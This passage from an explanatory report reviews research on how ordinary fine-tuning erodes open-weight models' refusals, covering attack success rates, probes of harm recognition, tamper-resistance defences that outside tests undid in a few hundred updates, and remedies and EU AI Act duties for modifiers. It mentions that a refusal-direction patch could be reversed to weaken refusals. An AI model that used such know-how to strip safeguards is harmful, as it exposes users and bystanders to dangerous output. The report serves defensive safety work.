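| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |

Even 10,000 extra safety examples gave little protection when fine-tuning updated every weight. A version that learned to refuse through DPO went from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples, so the weakness is not limited to supervised safety training. But a company that used LoRA on 100 examples would have seen no loss in the released model. Training every weight also lowered that model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues consider such losses mild compared with the collapse in refusals, but many companies would notice a drop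 of nearly 14 points.

The team traced the failure inside the model by reading off which first word each layer favoured. In the safety-trained model, refusal words overtook compliant ones in the late layers. After fine-tuning, refusal words still rose, but compliant words rose earlier and stayed ahead.

The researchers also copied the final layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where the damage began, because the final layer's state almost directly determines the first word, and copying it would restore the refusal in any case.

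Refusals came back quickly with further training. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" also lowered the rate, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had kept its knowledge of what is harmful. But Qi and colleagues found that a refusal opening works almost as well on base models that never had safety training, so its effect cannot show that anything from safety training survived.

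### Harmful requests the model still recognises

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, published in November 2026, provides stronger evidence that models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion weights. For each original model, the researchers fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

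They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed markers that follow the request and signal the start of the assistant's turn. The model predicts the first word of its reply at this last marker.

The probe worked as well at the end of the request in every fine-tuned model as it had before fine-tuning. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it gave the harmful one the higher score more than 99.8% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

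In models where fine-tuning had raised harmful compliance by at least ten points, the gap the probe measured between harmful and harmless requests at the final marker shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a request for instructions on robbing a bank originally scored 1.02 at this marker, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. The score fell to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and the model answered the request. After training on school mathematics, the score was 1.01 and the model refused.

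Fine-tuning also somewhat reduced the separation at this position for a probe of request length, which is unrelated to harm. But the loss of separation for harmfulness followed the loss of refusals much more closely, and within a single model it was greatest for the requests the model answered.

The near-perfect scores are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. On requests from new sources, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% at the final marker. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the researchers do not claim that the change at the marker causes the loss of refusals.

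These results suggest that a repair would have to restore the connection between the model's recognition of harm and the opening of its reply, but would not have to teach the model again what is harmful. This may be why ten examples were enough for Guo and colleagues. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the weights without erasing it.

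Nobody has yet shown that the surviving signal at the request can be used to restore refusals. A company that runs its own copy of a model could sooner use it to flag harmful requests, by applying a probe fitted to the original model to the fine-tuned version. The company could also use a reading at the final marker to rank several versions by how much refusal each had lost.

### Poor training settings

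Kim and colleagues dispute that harmless fine-tuning must do much damage. They argue that high learning rates and small batches push a model out of its safety basin, and that gentler training can teach the same task without doing so. Better settings lowered Llama-2's attack success rate after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%, and slightly raised its conversation score, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of ten. After training on Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, with a slightly lower conversation score.

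The better settings also helped two other models considerably, though their rates stayed higher than Llama-2's. The rate after training on Dolly fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. However, all three models answered fewer harmless requests than they did with ordinary training. On a harder test of disguised harmful requests, Llama-2 trained with the better settings still gave unsafe answers 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary version.

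Qi and colleagues designed their experiments to test the opening-words account, but the results are also some of the best evidence for this view. In one set of runs, they limited how far training could change the first five tokens of a reply. In another, they used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The table gives the attack success rate against Llama-2 in percent.

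| Training data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

When the model was fine-tuned on chat summaries, the warm-up alone prevented most of the loss of safety without making the model worse at the task. Protecting the opening tokens did almost nothing without the warm-up. The warm-up made no difference when the training data was openly harmful, so gentle training settings protect only against accidental loss of safety.

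The learning rate may also explain why the losses in Guo and colleagues' experiments were so severe. When Guo and colleagues trained every weight, they used the same rate at which Kim and colleagues' Llama-2 lost its refusals early and did not recover them with longer training. When Llama-2 was trained at a lower rate, longer training reduced its attack success rate from 15.6% to 8.6%.

Other results make good settings look less dependable. Guan and colleagues found that harm peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so a smaller batch is not always worse. Fraser and colleagues note that published studies conflict on whether longer training helps or hurts. Llama-3.1's rate still reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples with LoRA, which Kim and colleagues found less damaging than training every weight. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs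 in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that a developer can improve a model's abilities only so far without giving up safety.

Differences between datasets are harder to explain by training settings. The November 2026 study trained seven chat models on five datasets, with identical LoRA settings and three seeds for each combination. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18, and on programming instructions in 15. School mathematics weakened them in only one model, and medical exam questions in none.

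### Which explanations fit together

The opening-words account and the broken-link account may describe the same failure at two levels of detail. The internal state at the final marker produces the first word of the reply, so a weaker signal there would make "I cannot" less likely. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which proposes a way to extend refusals deeper into a reply, also finds alignment concentrated in the markers that introduce the assistant's turn. The results for the single refusal direction are consistent with this, since at the final marker it kept 43% of its separation in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 88% in the others.

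Settings and data then determine how much training affects this weak point. The evidence suggests that both matter a lot, because a warm-up can remove most of the safety loss on the same data, and a change of data can do so with the same settings. This combination also explains the early collapse better than elasticity does. In experiments so far, similarity between the training data and the original safety data has had at most a small effect.

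The evidence is clearest against simple forgetting, which the 2023 study suggested as a possible cause. A model that had forgotten which requests are harmful would no longer distinguish them internally from harmless ones, but all 138 fine-tuned models still did.

Researchers still disagree about where the link breaks. Guo and colleagues place the failure in the final layer, but in the November study the change was detectable by halfway through the layers in five of the eight models. Repairing only the final layer might therefore miss where the failure starts.

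Someone could test the opening-words account more directly by training two copies of the model on the retailer's chats. Both copies would get the same settings and the same 5,000 replies, but in one set each reply would start with the model's usual friendly opening. If abrupt openings cause most of the damage, the copy trained with the friendly openings should keep most of its refusals. If the cause is elasticity or the subject of the chats, both copies should lose about the same number of refusals.

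## Trials of methods that preserve or restore safety

The developer of an open-weight model can try to make its safety training withstand changes made after release. A company that later fine-tunes the model can protect its refusals during that training or repair them afterwards. Researchers have designed the developer's methods mainly to resist deliberate removal of safeguards, and the results have been poor. The company's options work better and some require almost no extra resources, although a badly chosen one can leave a model less safe than no remedy.

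### What the original developer can do

Vaccine and Booster, two methods from 2024, change the safety training itself. Vaccine adds small disturbances to the model's internal states while the model learns to refuse, so that it can still refuse when later training shifts those states. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much it would learn from that step.

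*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a more ambitious method, which simulates many kinds of hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. The researchers tested the adjusted model against 26 simulated attackers in biosecurity alone. The method did better than earlier safeguards, but its protection varied when later training differed from the kinds it had simulated.

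*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises a series of outside tests in which a few hundred training updates or fewer undid existing tamper-resistance methods. In two of those tests, tamper-resistant training also made models less fluent and less capable. *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, concludes that current tamper-resistance defences are largely unsuccessful.

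A few hundred updates is not many, since the furniture retailer would make about 940 by going through its 5,000 chats three times in batches of 16. But its chats contain nothing harmful, so a method that fails against an attacker might still prevent an accidental loss of safety training. In one experiment, the deeper refusals that Qi and colleagues taught Llama-2 prevented such a loss.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that a model with weakened refusals has less to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that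 contained these terms. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which was less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. At $5 per GPU-hour, it would cost $14,400.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, the team ran these tests itself. The models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool.

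Filtering removes knowledge, so it does nothing to preserve refusals. The team did not train its models to hold conversations, so there were no refusals to measure. A model can write an abusive message or a convincing fraudulent email without rare knowledge, and no developer could filter out everything that teaches it how. When OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight models, it reduced one very serious risk to companies that fine-tune them. For most of the requests in the usual safety tests, safety still depends on the model refusing.

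### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest method is to mix harmful requests, paired with safe replies, into the fine-tuning data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 such examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Adding a few hundred, or about 3% of the data, made the models much safer without significantly lowering their scores on standard tests of ability. Models trained on too many safety examples began refusing harmless requests, such as questions about how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues started from models without safety training, so they were teaching refusals for the first time.

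Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the effect of the number of safety examples more finely. They used LoRA to train a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a varying number of safety examples. They chose the safety examples either at random or by taking only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across types of harm. In one test they scored the harm in the model's replies from 0 to 4, and in another they measured the attack success rate of requests reworded to get past refusals.

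| Safety examples added | Share of the ordinary data | Harm score, random | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The harm score was 2.37 with no safety examples, so the first 50 made little difference. Most of the benefit came between 50 and 250 examples, and going from 500 to 1,000 lowered the attack success rate by less than two points. Careful selection helped most when there were few examples, so a company that can easily get 500 has little need for it. Pham and colleagues also found that very large numbers of safety examples made the model refuse more harmless requests.

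The retailer could therefore start with a few hundred examples. Pham and colleagues always used 20,000 ordinary examples, so their results can't show whether the number of safety examples matters or their share of the data does. Even 500 examples averaging 200 tokens each would add only 300,000 tokens over three passes, or about 45 cents at the rate used in the $9 estimate for the whole job.

The quality of the examples matters far more than their price. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation. They added 1% safety data to each task, roughly 70 to 100 examples from one of two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the seven tasks. "Selected" means the team picked the examples with its own method.

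| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 59.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 50.1 | 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 88.3 | 62.4 |

Adding random examples from Aegis cut Llama 3's rate by almost two-thirds, but adding the same number from BeaverTails nearly tripled it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Using only replies that a classifier had labelled as refusals of harmful requests, balanced across types of harm, brought Llama 3's rate down to 27.9%, which is still higher than with no added safety examples. A company that mixed in examples from a well-known safety collection without testing the result could easily make its model less safe.

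The selection method looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. It gives each reply a refusal score R, which is high when the model's internal state resembles its state for known refusals and low when it resembles its state for harmful answers. The value of a safety example is then

R(reply in the example) − R(model's own reply to the same request).

The two scores are similar when the model already refuses a request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, so the example teaches it little. An example is worth including when the gap is large, as it is if the model would help someone forge a prescription. A company without access to the model's internal states could roughly approximate this method by sending the model each harmful request and keeping the ones it answers. In a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, examples chosen this way consistently worked better than ones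 the model already refused.

Task accuracy usually stayed within about two percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning, but there were exceptions. For example, Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 51.2% with selected BeaverTails examples. The safety gain depended on the task. Random Aegis examples cut Llama 3's attack success rate from 31.0% to 5.4% after mathematics training, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% after programming training and from 14.0% to 12.0% after translation training. A company building a programming assistant is therefore likely to see a smaller safety gain than average.

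Over-refusal generally rose as the models became safer, but the wording of the safety examples can limit it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares replies that simply decline with replies that only explain why the request is a problem. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous after training on 256 flat refusals, and 24% after training on 1,024. After training on either number of explanations, it answered 71%. In all of these cases, it complied with at most 3% of AdvBench's harmful requests. On another set of malicious requests, however, it complied with 6% after training on 256 explanations, compared with 2% after training on flat refusals.

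All of these experiments trained models on example answers. Companies that train with rewards, as Cursor and Harvey did, would have to include harmful requests among the tasks and reward the model for declining them. The results do not show how many such tasks would be enough.

### Limiting how far the weights move

A company can instead restrict the training so that it changes the original model less. LoRA does this as a side effect of saving memory. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 7.3% to 57.9% when they updated every weight, but only to 9.1% with LoRA. The model's general knowledge score fell from 74.3% to 50.6% when they updated every weight and to 71.7% with LoRA. LoRA protected Llama-3.1-8B much less on the same data.

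The same team tried a method called adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which looks for weights that would still work after a small disturbance. Instead of minimising the loss L at the current weights θ, the basic form of the method solves

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), for all disturbances ε no larger than ρ.

At each update, ASAM finds the nearby change in the weights that would damage the model's performance most, scaling the change to the size of each weight, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. After 100 Alpaca examples, it lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate from 63.6% to 32.7%, but after 5,000 the rate was 60.3%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. LoRA was better in every comparison and takes less computation, so a company has little reason to choose ASAM.

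Methods designed to protect safety more directly also have uneven records. SafeLoRA's results varied between models and tasks in tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Gentler training settings prevent much of the accidental loss of safety in some models, but they may reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues found that the higher of two learning rates usually produced better task accuracy and a larger loss of safety. An engineer who tunes for accuracy alone will therefore tend to pick the riskier rate.

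### Patches that need no retraining

Two patches from November 2026 are meant for people who receive a finished model and may have neither the training data nor the money to repeat the safety training. Both use the original model to find a refusal direction, the pattern in its internal numbers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then strengthen that direction in the fine-tuned model's weights.

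Han and Takahashi make one patch for each family of models. If W is a weight matrix and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the patched matrix is

W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength. This multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest alone. With λ at 0.2, an output that measured 2 along the refusal direction now measures 2.4. Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single older processor for models of 1 to 2 billion weights, and the patch then fits any model fine-tuned from the same original. It can also be removed again.

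The table shows the average change in points for each group of fine-tuned models. Safety is 100 minus the attack success rate, and "harmless requests accepted" falls when over-refusal rises.

| Fine-tuned models | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from Llama 1B | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Four from Qwen 1.7B | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Four from Llama 8B | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
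| Four from Qwen 27B | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patch raised the small Llama models' score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original Instruct model's 55.8. But three of the eight probably never had the Instruct model's safety training, so the patch was partly adding refusals rather than restoring them. Three of the eight became worse overall when the researchers also counted over-refusal, help with cyberattacks and general ability. In the larger models, at both 8 billion and 27 billion weights, the patch reduced acceptance of harmless requests by more than it improved safety.

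An older method, RESTA, was about as good. It adds a different fixed change to the weights, and on the small Llama models it raised safety by 5.9 points and slightly increased the share of harmless requests accepted. SafetyLock, which adjusts the internal states while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but cut acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points. All these differences were measured using three judge models that often disagreed, and for some groups, using only a particular one of the judges would have turned the patch's safety gain into a loss.

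Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, add a restriction meant to reduce over-refusal. Their update is

W′ = W + αr(rᵀΠW)

where r is the original model's refusal direction and α the strength. The extra term Π keeps only those parts of the output that are most active when the model processes harmful requests. A question about invoices should barely activate them, so the patch should hardly affect the answer.

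The team tested it on published medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2 9B, using harmful requests from each model's own field.

| Fine-tuned model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in false refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 |
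| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 |

Even before the patch, the three Llama models complied with none of 100 blunt requests from AdvBench. A company that used only that test would have missed that its medical model was answering more than a quarter of the harmful medical requests.

Scores on professional tests rose or fell by at most 3.3 points. The largest loss on a general test was five points, in reading comprehension, for the Gemma finance model that gained most in safety. Results on long conversations included some large drops and some improvements. The rate of false refusals was very low, but Chhabra and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, which hospitals and banks often receive, would have been a harder test.

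Their patch also takes some work to apply, even without retraining, because its strength and other settings need tuning for each model. Both patches require the original model, so anyone who licensed a model such as Intercom's Fin Apex, whose original the company would not name, could not make one. Han and Takahashi plan a controlled release of their patches because the same technique could be used to weaken refusals.

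### Retraining a model for safety

More training can also restore refusals, and Guo and colleagues did this with very few safety examples. In most cases this had little effect on general test scores, but one repaired Llama model lost 10.6 points on reading comprehension. There was no such drop when the fine-tuning had used LoRA. The researchers did not report whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests, which training only on refusals might well cause.

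Reasoning models are a harder case, since a repair might damage the reasoning that the company trained them for. Latif and colleagues tried to repair VibeThinker-3B with evolution strategies, a method that needs no backward pass through the model. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their replies, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A further term pulls the weights back towards their starting point θ₀:

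new θ = θ + α × (direction that scored well) − αλ(θ − θ₀).

The judge model rewarded refusals of 15 harmful requests and helpful answers to 15 harmless ones. The model being trained also had a system prompt telling it to consider safety. The researchers removed this prompt for the test because they could not assume that users would supply one.

Harmful responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the rate of VibeThinker's original. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, or by one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the rate of harmful responses fell only to 13.8%. Standard reward training with GRPO left it at 15.2% and cut mathematics accuracy to 88.0%, though that run used different data and a different amount of computation.

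This result is promising, but it comes from a single training run. The same judge model supplied the rewards and scored the final test, and earlier experiments had used the test requests. The researchers also did not properly test for over-refusal. The repair used only 30 training requests, but the model generated 90,000 replies for the judge to grade, which would cost $900 at an assumed one cent per grade.

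Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) reports the largest recent commercial example. Scale AI sells this kind of safety training, so it has an interest in showing that open-weight models need it and that it works. It started from two Nemotron models as Nvidia had released them, so the work shows how far extra training can improve a model's safety but does not test whether it can undo the damage from a customer's fine-tuning.

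Scale measured the result for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on FORTRESS, its own test of 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Lower scores are better on both halves. The figures are for the model with reasoning switched on.

| Stage | Risk score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | no increase |
| After further training, including DPO | 15.3 | 12.5% |

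The supervised stage cut the risk score by five points without increasing refusals. The later stages cut it by another 5.5 points, but the model then refused roughly 22 more of the 500 harmless requests than it had originally. A defence agency might accept that trade-off, while a business whose customers often ask innocent questions about chemicals or medicines might prefer to stop after the supervised stage. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not drop.

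Reasoning made Lightning much safer, which it did not do for the Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested. With reasoning off, Lightning's risk score fell from 56.4 to 38.1 after the extra training, but the retrained version was still riskier than the released one with reasoning on. A company that disables reasoning to save time could therefore lose more safety than the extra training added.

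In a separate project, Scale AI trained the larger Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline requests to profile people, such as guessing which job applicants were born abroad. The share it declined rose from 8% to 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of comparable tasks that didn't involve profiling. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas missing from the training data. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186 in computing. Writing the requests and their lawful counterparts was a separate expense, and probably a larger one. The $186 also doesn't include the work behind the FORTRESS improvement.

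### What filters can and cannot replace

A company can leave the weakened model as it is and add a separate classifier that reads each request, each reply or both, and blocks what looks harmful. The company can update this classifier without retraining the main model. But unlike safety examples in the training data, the classifier adds computation to every conversation.

In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the retailer's harmful answers from five to 23 in a million chats a year. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers would let through about two, fewer than the original model's five without a filter. So for ordinary text, a good filter can more than make up for the lost refusals. But if the filter also wrongly blocks one harmless chat in 1,000, it interrupts about 1,000 customers a year to stop 21 harmful answers.

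This arithmetic assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch any harmful answer, but the answers that get past both the weakened model and the filter may be those that look least harmful. Even with the filter, the retailer would let through more than four times as many harmful answers as it would with the same filter around the original model, so the two protections work best together.

Filters are less effective for agents. A classifier can detect instructions for making a weapon, but a command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the user still needs the files. To judge the command, the filter would need information about what the agent should have checked first. Permission limits and human approval can replace some of this checking, but they don't train the model to look for hazards. A content filter may also miss bad medical or financial advice that is polite and breaks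 no obvious rule.

A filter also protects only the people who use the model through it. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose computers have no outside connection, so no provider can check the requests. The agency could install its own filter, but someone there would have to know it is needed and keep it up to date.

### The remedies compared

The percentages and scores in this table come from different tests, so readers can compare each remedy's result with its own starting point but not with the results of other remedies.

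| Remedy | Cost | Effect in trials | Side effects | Who must choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to survive tampering | Heavy computing before release | Fails most outside tests | Less fluent and capable in some tests | Original developer |
| Filtering pretraining data | Under 1% of training compute | Lasting gaps in dangerous knowledge; refusals unaffected | None found on unrelated tasks | Original developer |
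| Mixing in safety examples | Cents of computing, plus finding good examples | Llama 3: 20.2% to 7.5% with a good set, 59.2% with a poor one | More over-refusal; accuracy usually within two points | Company that fine-tunes |
| LoRA instead of training every weight | Saves money | Qwen2.5 after 5,000 examples: 9.1% instead of 57.9% | Much weaker protection for Llama 3.1 | Company that fine-tunes |
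| Patch by Han and Takahashi | Minutes per model family | Safety up 1.3 to 8.5 points | More over-refusal; some models worse overall | Anyone who runs the model |
| Patch by Chhabra and colleagues | Tuning for each model | Best case 71.8% to 7.0%, worst 8.5% to 7.1% | Few false refusals on an easy test | Anyone who runs the model |
| Repair by Latif and colleagues | 90,000 replies to generate and grade | 15.4% to 9.9% | One more maths error in 200; over-refusal untested | Anyone able to train the model |
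| Retraining by Scale AI | $186 of computing for the profiling project | FORTRESS risk 25.8 to 15.3 | Over-refusal 8.0% to 12.5% | Company that runs the model, or a supplier it pays |
| Filter around the model | Extra computing on every request | Depends on the filter | Delay and false alarms | Whoever runs the model |

For the retailer, the sensible choice is LoRA with moderate settings and a few hundred safety examples that include reasons, followed by a test of the finished model. This would add well under a dollar to the computing bill for training. Adding a filter would also be reasonable, especially if the test showed that the examples had not worked. The patches are more useful to someone who has inherited a fine-tuned model and cannot retrain it.

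### Why cheap remedies may still go unused

The main obstacle is probably that nothing prompts the retailer to look for a remedy. The lost refusals show up only when somebody asks for something harmful, and most of the resulting harm may fall on people who have never been customers. Over-refusal annoys paying customers immediately, so a manager who compares complaints before and after adding safety examples could conclude that the examples made the product worse.

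The remedies also take more attention than their prices suggest. A poor set of examples can triple the attack success rate, so the retailer can't safely add any without testing the result. The engineer may reasonably doubt that a method tested on 7-billion-parameter models with public data will work on a different model with different training data. Companies the size of Cursor or Harvey can easily afford the remedies, but almost none of this research covers models as large as theirs or training that lasts for months.

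Some companies will assume that someone else is responsible for the problem. The original developer has already done the safety training, the training service has checked the file, and a business that buys a finished model may not know it was fine-tuned. Any of them may still have a legal duty to act.

Training services are in the best position to change this, because they could add a well-tested set of safety examples to every customer's job unless the customer opts out. Results from Fraser and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have done something similar with GPT-4o mini. The service would need to choose the examples and check for over-refusal only once for each model it offers, and even small customers unaware of the problem would benefit. Companies that download the weights and train the model themselves would still have to add the examples.

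## Who must test a model after it has been changed

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American state laws on AI require the furniture retailer to check whether its fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. Most of the duties in these laws apply to companies that train very large models, identified by how much computing they use. A firm that spends $9 on training uses far too little to qualify. Its remaining duties depend on the product it sells, the original model's licence and the terms of any training service it used.

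### The European one-third line

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as a provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

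The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, as a practical sign of such a change. A modifier normally becomes a provider if

compute of the modification > ⅓ × compute of the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active weights × training tokens. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the line is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. The retailer's three passes through its chats total 6 million tokens, which take about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or somewhat fewer with LoRA. To reach the line, the job would have to be more than 800,000 times as large, which would cost about $7.5 million at the same price per token.

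If eWEEK reported Cursor's statement correctly, Cursor used about three times as much compute to modify the model as was used to train the original, which puts Composer 2 above the threshold.

| Job | Compute, as a share of the original's | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's LoRA job | 0.00004% | Far below the line |
| Thomson Reuters' continued pretraining, if the original had 30 trillion tokens | 0.7% | About one-fiftieth of the line |
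| Commission's line | 33.3% | |
| Composer 2, on eWEEK's account | 300% | Nine times the line |

Selling Composer 2 only through its own editor would not exempt Cursor, because the Commission counts a model built into an app as on the market. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Cursor could argue that this exclusion covers a coding model, but a model built on Kimi K2.5 can probably do much more than write code.

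If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. Which threshold applies could matter for a model like Harvey's Tenet. If each GPU averaged 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Tenet's 216,000 GPU-hours of training come to about 7.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a quarter of the higher threshold but 23 times the lower one. Harvey could probably estimate Kimi K3's training compute well enough to use the ordinary one-third rule, though, and Tenet would then almost certainly fall below that threshold.

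The one-third threshold still seems to be current. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, mentions no new rule for modifiers. It dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

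### What a new provider would owe

A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. It must document the changes and the new training data, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the data it used and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The documentation must include how the company tested the model and what it found. But for an ordinary general-purpose model, none of these duties requires the company to run a specific safety test, such as comparing the model's refusals before and after the change.

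Substantial testing duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. If we assume for illustration that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens, the original training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and Cursor's further training about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Cursor would then have turned a model below the threshold into one above it.

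The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models, restricting access to the market, and fining a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Compute as a measure of safety loss

The amount of compute used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how many refusals it loses. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 examples that were harmless in content but risky to train on, its compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 71%. If those examples averaged 200 tokens and the model saw each one five times, it trained on 100,000 tokens. Meta had pretrained it on 2 trillion, or 20 million times as many. Longer fine-tuning does not reliably do more damage either.

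Some changes need hardly any training. Markovic reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that merging two models, or compressing one to make it cheaper to run, can also weaken safety protections. A merge may consist of averaging two sets of weights, which takes very little computation, so no threshold based on training compute would cover it.

The Commission's guidelines present compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", not as a measure of lost refusals, and defend it as fairly easy for companies to estimate. A relative threshold also avoids penalising people who modify large models, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission expected few modifications to cross the threshold at first and said it might change its approach as the market develops.

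A one-third threshold therefore works reasonably well for its stated purpose of finding modifications big enough to produce what is effectively a new model, but it excludes nearly all the fine-tuning that researchers have found to damage safety. Lowering it would not help much, because a 1% threshold would still not cover the retailer or Thomson Reuters.

### Duties that come with the product

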